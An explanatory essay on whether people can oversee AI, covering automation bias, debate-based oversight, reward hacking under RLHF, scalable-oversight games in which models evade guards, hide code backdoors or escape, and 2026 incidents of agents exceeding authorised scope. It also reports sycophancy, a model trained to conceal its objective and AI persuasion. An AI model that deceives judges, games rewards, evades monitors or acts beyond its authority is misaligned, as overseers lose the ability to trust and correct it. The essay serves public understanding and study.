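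People tend to defer to automated systems and think less hard about a decision once a machine has suggested one. Psychologists call this automation bias. It leads to errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when someone follows its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Police in Detroit made an error of commission when they arrested a man solely because facial recognition software had matched him to a suspect, although the match was clearly wrong.

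Green (2021) recounts this case in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and reviews 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict only decisions made entirely by an algorithm, so an official can comply by approving whatever it recommends. Others rely on officials to overrule bad advice, but most studies found that people are poor at telling which advice to overrule. The strictest policies require "meaningful" oversight without defining the term. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust the algorithm more even when the output was wrong, and automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check. Green concludes that such policies create false confidence in flawed systems and let agencies blame junior staff for the results.

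That evidence predates modern chatbots, but a large European experiment found much the same. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a biased AI or a fair one. The participants followed the advice 55 percent of the time in both cases, so their rejections did not filter out the bias. Because they rejected almost half of the recommendations, an auditor who looked only at how often they overruled the AI might have thought the oversight was working.

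The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The AI designed to be fair reduced gender bias, which suggests that correcting a system beforehand works better than relying on people to correct its output.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) describes a similar experiment with 528 people. In each trial, they chose three of five job candidates to interview, and four of the five were equally well qualified. They chose first without AI and then with neutral, severely biased and moderately biased recommendations. Their choices mirrored the AI's racial bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports that adding a human monitor increased the uptake of automated decision-making but decreased its accuracy.

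The European Union's AI Act nevertheless relies on human oversight. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their capabilities and limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the systems. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness may not help much, because the bias persisted despite training in the studies that Green reviewed.

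These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A companion chatbot would usually not count as high-risk.

### Two systems argue and a person decides

A competent person with enough time could check a hiring recommendation. Scalable oversight is meant to help people judge work they could not judge unaided. In its best-studied form, debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less expert person or model decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

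Suppose a jury has to decide whether a companion chatbot made a user dependent over six months. The transcript is a million words long, and no juror will read it all. Two AI systems argue opposite sides. One cites three evenings when the chatbot talked the user out of seeing her sister. The other replies with messages showing that the sister had been cruel to her. The jurors can then decide by reading a few pages, provided each system has a reason to point out what the other leaves out.

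Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single consultant argues for an assigned answer that is typically wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that in experiments with human consultants, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In an experiment described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result.

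Two early experiments with debate had encouraging results. Both used questions about a long story that the debaters could read and the judges could not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used human debaters. Judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent of the time with a consultant. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent without help. For weaker AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent.

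These results are hard to generalise because the debaters could supply evidence from the hidden story as well as arguments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that when researchers removed this advantage, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

Their own experiment comes closer to the public's situation, because 507 ordinary people judged subjects they knew little about. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. With a single consultant, accuracy went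 from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could be chance.

The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. There were only two possible answers, so judges who tossed a coin after the debate would have improved from 41.3 to about 50 percent. With around 100 people in each version of the experiment, the final figure also has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it is not clearly better than guessing. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found a benefit from debate, which helped people assess claims about COVID-19 without seeing the scientific sources.

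Groups did better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' answers and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. In the debate and discussion groups, 61.3 percent of all judgements were correct, compared with 75 percent of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about a quarter of judgements were that confident, so a regulator that relied on them would need another way to settle the remaining cases.

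AI judges are cheaper than people, but debate did not reliably make them more accurate. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, possibly by chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. AI judges on panels also tended to conform. When seven copies of one model discussed a case, judges in a correct minority switched to the majority's answer 16.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent for judges in an incorrect minority. On panels that mixed different models, judges in an incorrect minority switched more often than those in a correct one, which is a reason not to use one company's model for every judge.

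In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for the mixed results. In their experiment, a strong model attempted programming or logic problems, a critic said whether each solution was right, and a weaker model judged the solution. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic to rely on.

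Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But if people behave similarly, a citizen who judges a debate needs objections she can check herself, such as a quoted passage or a failed test, or she will still have to trust an expert.

### Training a model to satisfy its judge

Most of these experiments did not use the judge's verdicts to train the debaters. When verdicts are used in training, the model can learn to exploit any predictable mistakes the judge makes, which researchers call reward hacking.

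Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgements. People had three minutes to check each answer and ten to check each program. In one version of the story task, they accepted 41.0 percent of wrong answers before the model's training and 65.1 percent after it. For wrong programs, the acceptance rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models had barely improved at either task, but they had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run.

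Faults in the experiment may explain much of this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the stories. The model being trained saw extracts so short that 86 to 88 percent of examples lacked the information needed to answer, so it could do little except sound plausible. When Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults in one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent and the reward hacking disappeared.

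They did not repeat the tests with human judges or rerun the programming experiment, so they weakened Wen and colleagues' result but did not fully refute it. They also accept that training on approval can encourage a model to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the general concern. After training on human feedback, more than 80 percent of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, but the model also used more misleading language, such as vague "weasel words" on political questions.

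Debate, in which a critic raises objections to a model's answers, might keep a judge from being misled during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems with known answers. A weaker model judged a stronger model's solutions. Without a critic, the stronger model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the stronger model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 percent and did not decline afterwards. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points).

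The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain complicated objections. They think debate training will probably lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the players. They could see it happening in mathematics because they had the correct answers, but nobody has a set of correct answers for whether a chatbot fosters dependence.

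### A contest between unequal players

Oversight may work today and still fail as the systems pull further ahead of their overseers. To estimate how fast this could happen, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game. A Guard tries to keep control, and a usually more capable Houdini tries to get past it. Language models of different abilities played both roles in four games, and the researchers gave each model an Elo rating for each role. If the Guard's rating is E(G) and Houdini's is E(H), the Guard wins with probability

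p = 1/(1 + 10^((E(H) − E(G))/400)).

Equal ratings give even odds. If Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard's chance is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 percent.

Those are ratings in a particular game. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. A 400-point lead in general ability can become a larger or smaller lead in a game, depending on how much general ability helps there. At noughts and crosses, for example, extra ability stops helping once both players know how to force a draw. The table gives the Guard's estimated chance of success when Houdini leads by 400 points in general ability.

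| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out, as a group of villagers, which player is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that Houdini has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

A Debate judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so 51.7 percent means that the judge adds almost nothing. In the other games, a player who acted at random would almost never win, which helps explain why Debate looks by far the safest.

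These estimates already allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. For example, a game might favour the Guard by 400 points when both players have the same general ability, with each extra point of general ability adding one point to a player's rating. A Houdini with 400 points more general ability would then have even odds. With one intermediate model, each step covers 200 points, and the Guard has about a 76 percent chance of winning each. Both steps have to succeed, so the overall chance is 0.76², or about 58 percent. With two intermediate models, it falls to 56 percent because the extra step adds another chance of failure.

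The games leave out much of what matters in practice. All the Guards were language models, so the results do not show how well people would do. The researchers instructed the Houdinis to deceive, and a model that had learned deception in training might behave differently. The debaters always opposed each other, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to fool the judge. The hidden flaws in the programs were often obvious to people, and role-playing an escape is much easier than escaping. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although successive models may miss the same kinds of flaws.

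The percentages are therefore poor forecasts of real oversight, but the differences between games are more informative. In debate, greater ability helped the judges but not the debaters. In Backdoor Code, it helped Houdini more than the Guard, mainly because stronger models more often produced a hidden flaw that worked. A public that wants to keep control should prefer kinds of oversight in which greater ability helps the overseer.

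### What developers found out in 2026

Some of the clearest oversight failures of 2026 happened inside AI companies, where the public could not have checked anything. About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents took part in July's attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

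Anthropic took longer to report a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). At both companies, agents did things that no one had authorised.

OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had shown that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). These checks worked, since OpenAI found the fault before release and acted on it. But the company ran the tests and made the decision itself, and the public learned about it from the press.

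OpenAI has also reported that its newest model's reasoning is less readable. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and overseers can read these steps for signs that a model is planning something it should not. If the steps become harder to follow, overseers lose a check that does not require them to be as capable as the model. These events support one premise of the technical argument for loss of control, that developers cannot reliably check what they build. In each case, however, people eventually discovered what had happened.

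### Leaving the checks to independent evaluators

Members of the public may not need to check outputs themselves. As supporters of delegation suggest, they could leave that to independent evaluators.

Evaluators can find more when they have more access to a system. In an exercise at Anthropic in 2025, researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to discover its hidden objective. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with it, failed. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have since released a copy of the model so that others can test auditing methods (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). The four teams knew they were in an exercise and could expect to find something, whereas a real evaluator may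 be looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

To do the job for the public, evaluators would need at least:

- the model's internal workings, training data and written reasoning, and a version without the filters that block some of its answers
- access before release, and to systems that a company uses only internally, since the agents that caused the 2026 incidents were not acting for customers
- records of incidents, and permission to question staff about them
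- enough time and computing power, and AI tools that the developer under examination did not build
- funding that does not depend on a favourable result, and the right to publish without the company's approval

Companies could grant all this voluntarily, or audit laws could require it.

Evaluators would still be people supervising machines, so automation bias could affect them too. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful. A monitoring program catches nine of the ten but also flags 1 percent of the harmless actions. The evaluators receive about 10,000 alerts a day, and fewer than one in a thousand concerns a harmful action. Someone who has just dismissed 900 false alarms may well dismiss the next alert without reading it.

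The public therefore needs evidence that the evaluators can catch faults. Green proposes a similar requirement for government algorithms. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish a report with its reasons for using it and evidence that its plan for human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the report. For a chatbot, the evidence in such a report might be that evaluators found 45 of 50 faults that another team had planted. A citizen can judge whether that is good enough without knowing how the evaluators found the faults.

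### A test with planted faults

Researchers could use planted faults to measure whether people are losing the ability to check AI. They would train 50 models with different hidden faults, including one that encourages users to depend on it only after weeks of conversation. They would mix these with 50 sound models so that no one could get a perfect score by calling every model faulty. The researchers would randomly assign panels of citizens and professional evaluators to work unaided, with one AI adviser, or with two AI systems that argue opposite sides.

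Repeating the test on each new generation of models would matter most. If panels that used debate found 80 percent of the faults in one generation, 78 percent in the next and 79 percent in the one after, with no increase in false alarms, people could reasonably keep relying on the method. If the figures were 80, 60 and 40 percent, models could soon be breaking a rule against encouraging dependence without anyone noticing. The developer should also train the debaters against similar judges before each test, because a method may work well until the debaters learn the judges' weaknesses.

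Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones. To check this, companies could record who first noticed each real incident and how long it took. If victims keep noticing before developers and evaluators do, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, good scores on planted faults should not reassure anyone that real faults will be caught.

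## Do users steer interactive systems, or do the systems steer them?

Evaluators can check a chatbot before release, but some of its later behaviour depends on what each user asks it to do. Months of earlier conversations with it may influence those requests. Personalisation therefore gives people control only if the system does what they ask and has not led them to ask for it.

### The controls that users have

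Besides giving a chatbot instructions and letting it remember her, a user can change its settings. ChatGPT offers base styles such as "Friendly" and separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm, according to OpenAI (2026). She can also rate its answers, which may affect how the company trains the model for everybody, or switch to a rival chatbot.

The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit hurts a company but doesn't show it what to fix. Leaving also gets harder as a chatbot becomes more personal. Someone who has spent a year telling a chatbot about her work and family has to start again elsewhere unless she can take its memory with her, so the memory that gives her more control over its replies also weakens her threat to leave.

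### Asking for one change and getting two

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured how precisely models follow requests to rewrite a text. They scored texts from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They could then compare the changes in score that a model produced with those requested in an instruction such as "make this much harder to read and slightly longer".

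Suppose a user wants a text to be 0.3 harder to read, and the model makes it 0.3 harder but also 0.3 more formal. The text has moved √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42 in total, and the sideways part is 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71 of that. In the main test of 2,048 requests, the median for Llama 3.3 70B, which did best on this measure, was 0.718. Its typical rewrite therefore went sideways about as far as it went in the right direction. (The measure also counts changing the requested attributes in the wrong proportions.)

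Models tended to make a text more formal when a user asked for it to be harder to read, and they did worse when the user wanted it harder but less formal. More detailed instructions did not remove most of the side effects. Chang and colleagues then trained a small model on a simpler version of the task, with two attributes. Training reduced its average error from 0.300 to 0.119, but the sideways share stayed about the same, at 0.147 before and 0.160 after. The share before training was low partly because the model returned 13 percent of the texts unchanged.

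In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) gave people five attempts to get a model to produce a particular headline without using the headline's words in their prompts, and again found that the models were hard to steer. Both teams used models that are now old, and neither tested long conversations.

Side effects matter more when they concern honesty. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher reported in 2025 that training five models to be warmer raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as answering medical questions. The warmer models were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. The researchers changed the models' warmth through training rather than a setting, but anyone who turns up a chatbot's warmth would want to know whether it also becomes less accurate. *Does Steering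 Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes a suitable check for steering methods, which is to compare the steered and unsteered versions of a model on the same prompts for language quality, general ability and safety.

### Buttons on YouTube, feeds on X

Recommendation systems, which choose the next video or post, raised the question of user control before chatbots did. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation published a study of YouTube's controls by Ricks and McCrosky (2022), *Does This Button Work?*, with data from 22,722 volunteers. Deccan Herald's *YouTube's dislike button rarely shifts recommendations, researchers say* gives the reduction in similar unwanted recommendations for each control:

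| Control | Reduction | Left over from every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 57 |
| Removing a video from the watch history | 29% | 71 |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 88 |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 89 |

A dislike can mean "this video is bad" rather than "show me fewer like it", so a weak response to that button is defensible. A weak response to "not interested" is harder to defend. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* found that many of the people surveyed had resorted to trial and error.

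Outsiders have since shown that much stronger control over a feed is possible. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a browser extension, built by a Stanford-led team, that intercepts posts on X in batches of 35 before they reach the screen. A language model identifies posts that express hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and the extension moves them down the feed without deleting any. About 1,200 people used it for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. *Social Media Research Tool Lowers the Political Temperature* (Zaske, 2026) reports that those who saw less of this material felt warmer towards the opposing party than a control group did. X did not help with the experiment. However, the researchers chose the ranking rule, so the experiment provides little evidence of how users would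 steer a feed themselves.

Many people might not bother with such an extension. In a larger experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit, 17,095 people installed a similar one, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026)). Some may have removed it only because they were tired of taking part in a study.

Changing a setting may also fail to undo its earlier effects. La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador* describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on several current issues, though not towards a different party. People who switched away from it showed no comparable change. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had led people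 to follow conservative activists, and many kept following them after returning to the chronological feed.

### How ratings made GPT-4o flatter its users

Chatbot companies also learn from users' clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this contributed to the flattering version of GPT-4o that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, safe, consistent with its specification and popular with users. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

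A shift in the weights can change the result even if users' tastes stay the same. For example, a flattering answer might score 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal but 2 points higher on thumbs ratings. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer loses by 0.4 points (−0.8 + 0.4). With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it wins by 0.2 (−0.6 + 0.8), and training pushes the model towards flattery.

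The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The specification already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test for it and launched the update based on the users' reactions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

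In one sense users had controlled the model, because their clicks helped change it. But each click recorded only whether one reply had pleased one person. The update also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, and nobody had asked users whether they wanted a chatbot to do that. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits it relied too much on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that users soon tire of, but a user who depends on a chatbot may stay satisfied with it for years.

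### Protest, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from the following week. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, and about 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks. Others objected mainly to losing the choice. One user wrote that being able to pick whom she talked to was "a basic right". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general.

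Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, but not for free users. Sam Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people cared about the model's qualities, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. He promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed the model again (VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*).

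Subscribers who selected GPT-4o did not always get it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI confirmed ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. This may well have protected some people, but it also overrode users' choice in the conversations for which many had wanted GPT-4o.

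OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that users' feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure includes free users, who could not choose GPT-4o, it understates demand among those who could. Even 0.1 percent of 100 million users would be 100,000 people. More than 20,000 people reportedly signed a petition against the retirement (National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*), but this time OpenAI went ahead. Business customers kept the model in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

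The protests continued into October. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that some supporters now want OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that others can run it. Outside developers can still build on some versions of the model but will lose access to them on 14 January 2027, according to *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) on Digital Matters, a small technology blog.

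Protest had a faster and more visible effect than any of AI companies' formal consultations, reversing a decision within days, at least for people who paid. But the people who protest are those who care most and are willing to say so in public. A husband who was glad to see the model go had no reason to join #Keep4o, and neither did the families suing OpenAI. Ratings, by contrast, came from many more people but recorded very little about what each of them wanted.

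OpenAI never asked an informed and representative group of people whether to retire GPT-4o. Such a group might have kept it for adults, with safeguards, or retired it after six months' notice. Many protesters might also have accepted a compromise. Wu analysed 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that people discussed how companies should manage changes to a model, as well as whether OpenAI should keep GPT-4o.

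### What one conversation can do

Chatbots can change people's opinions as well as respond to them. The best measurements come from four experiments by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI model trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

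| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI models (first two experiments) | 13.9 points |

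Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to people, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

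The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Tailoring messages to each person may matter less, although *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that studies of tailoring conflict.

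More information did not always leave people better informed. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how much participants suspected the persuader of lying was only 0.05.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be chance. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade and paid participants to take part, so an ordinary chat about politics probably changes minds less. But participants had only one short conversation on each occasion,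 while many people use a chatbot every day. It is still unknown whether small effects accumulate over hundreds of conversations.

### Why people may prefer a system that harms them

Sycophancy can change how people judge their own conduct. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives. After talking to a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its replies higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that relied on ratings would therefore have kept the sycophantic model, even though it made users' relationships harder to repair.

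Training on ratings may also harm a small group without affecting the average user. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others properly. Real users are less predictable than simulated ones, but a company that tested such a model on a random sample of users could easily miss the problem.

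The evidence on emotional dependence is less clear. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led some to use it more. The study was also short compared with the length of people's attachments to GPT-4o.

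### When the system creates the demand

These findings make it harder to tell whether a chatbot gives people what they want. Suppose 30 percent of new users want an affectionate chatbot, the company makes it affectionate for everyone, and a year later 70 percent want it that way. A poll would then suggest that the company was serving its users well. But if the company had started with a plain chatbot, 70 percent might have come to want that instead, and the poll would have looked equally good.

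The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines how people sometimes adapt their wishes to what is available, like the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Their contentment therefore does not prove that they have what they would otherwise have chosen. If a chatbot can change what the public wants, people may say in surveys that they are satisfied with it even if they have no control over it.

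Some people see the GPT-4o protests as a case of a system steering its users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. That may be true of some protesters, but people who have used a model for a year also know things about it that outsiders don't. A company could also dismiss any inconvenient customer by saying she is emotionally attached to the model.

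Chatbots could influence even people who are trying to make an informed decision about AI. A Pew survey found that 42 percent of American adults use chatbots to search for information, according to Prem and Kshirsagar, who study technology policy at Princeton University. A citizen preparing to vote on rules for AI may therefore ask an AI system to explain the arguments. OpenAI tells its models not to hide relevant facts or viewpoints in order to nudge a user, and Anthropic trains Claude not to volunteer political opinions. Prem and Kshirsagar did not test how well these policies work.

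### Teachers and newspapers shape preferences too

One reply is that nobody forms preferences alone. Teachers give children a taste for novels, and newspapers persuade readers to worry about crime. If outside influence made a preference worthless, democracy would be worthless too. The test should therefore be whether the influence is acceptable, and philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to decide.

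One way to distinguish manipulation from other influence is to ask whether it depends on being hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. A teacher can tell her pupils that she hopes they will come to love novels without undermining her influence. A chatbot that says "I'll miss you" to keep a customer online would probably lose some of its influence if it gave that reason.

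John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted its development had she paid attention to the process. Many of GPT-4o's users could sincerely say this of their liking for its humour. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2023) examine the system instead, asking whether its training rewards it for changing people, whether it behaves as if it intended to, whether it does so covertly and whether anyone is harmed.

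None of these tests is enough alone. An open argument can rest on false claims that the listener cannot check. After a year of flattery from a chatbot, a user may sincerely approve of how she came to like it. Newspapers also make money by holding readers' attention, so a commercial motive does not distinguish chatbots from them.

A newspaper, however, prints much the same thing for all its readers, so rivals and critics can read it and object. A chatbot's conversations are private, differ between users and may adjust to a user's reactions within seconds. One company's model also has hundreds of millions of users. The comparison with newspapers therefore supports letting chatbots influence people under conditions that newspapers already meet, such as competition and outside scrutiny.

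### Following users from before they start

Polls of existing users cannot show which preferences people had before using a chatbot and which they developed because of it. To find out, researchers would need to recruit people who have barely used a chatbot, ask how affectionate they want one to be, and randomly assign 3,000 volunteers to a warm or a plain version for six months. Independent clinicians would watch for harm and could stop the trial.

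Suppose 40 percent of each group wanted warmth at the start, and after six months 65 percent of the warm group and 35 percent of the plain group did. The version people used would then account for a gap of 30 percentage points. Everyone would next take a month's break, read balanced evidence, and review some of their own conversations and their original answers about what they wanted. If the gap shrank to 5 points, the influence would be mostly temporary, and organisers of public forums could correct for it by including a similar break. If the gap only fell to 25 points, surveys of users would largely measure the effects of the company's earlier design decisions.

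The same volunteers could test the controls. Some would set a limit in advance, such as having the chatbot end personal conversations after half an hour. The researchers would record how often the chatbot complied and how often users cancelled the limit late at night, then ask users at the end whether they stood by setting the limit or cancelling it. If most regretted cancelling, a control they set in advance would serve them better than one they could change in the moment, but if most were glad they had cancelled, the company would have good reason to let them.

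## Must companies and governments act on what the public wants?

A company could ignore what people want, even if researchers could separate that from what a chatbot has taught them to want. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after users protested in 2025 and retired it despite their protests in 2026, and it was free to do either. American voters had more power in November 2026, when they decided directly whether companies could build large data centres in their towns.

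### Forty votes out of forty-one

Data centres house the computers that train and run AI models. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures about them and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects (Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*). *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) gives the figure as 46 of 47, which matches Ballotpedia's count for all of 2026, as reported in *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026).

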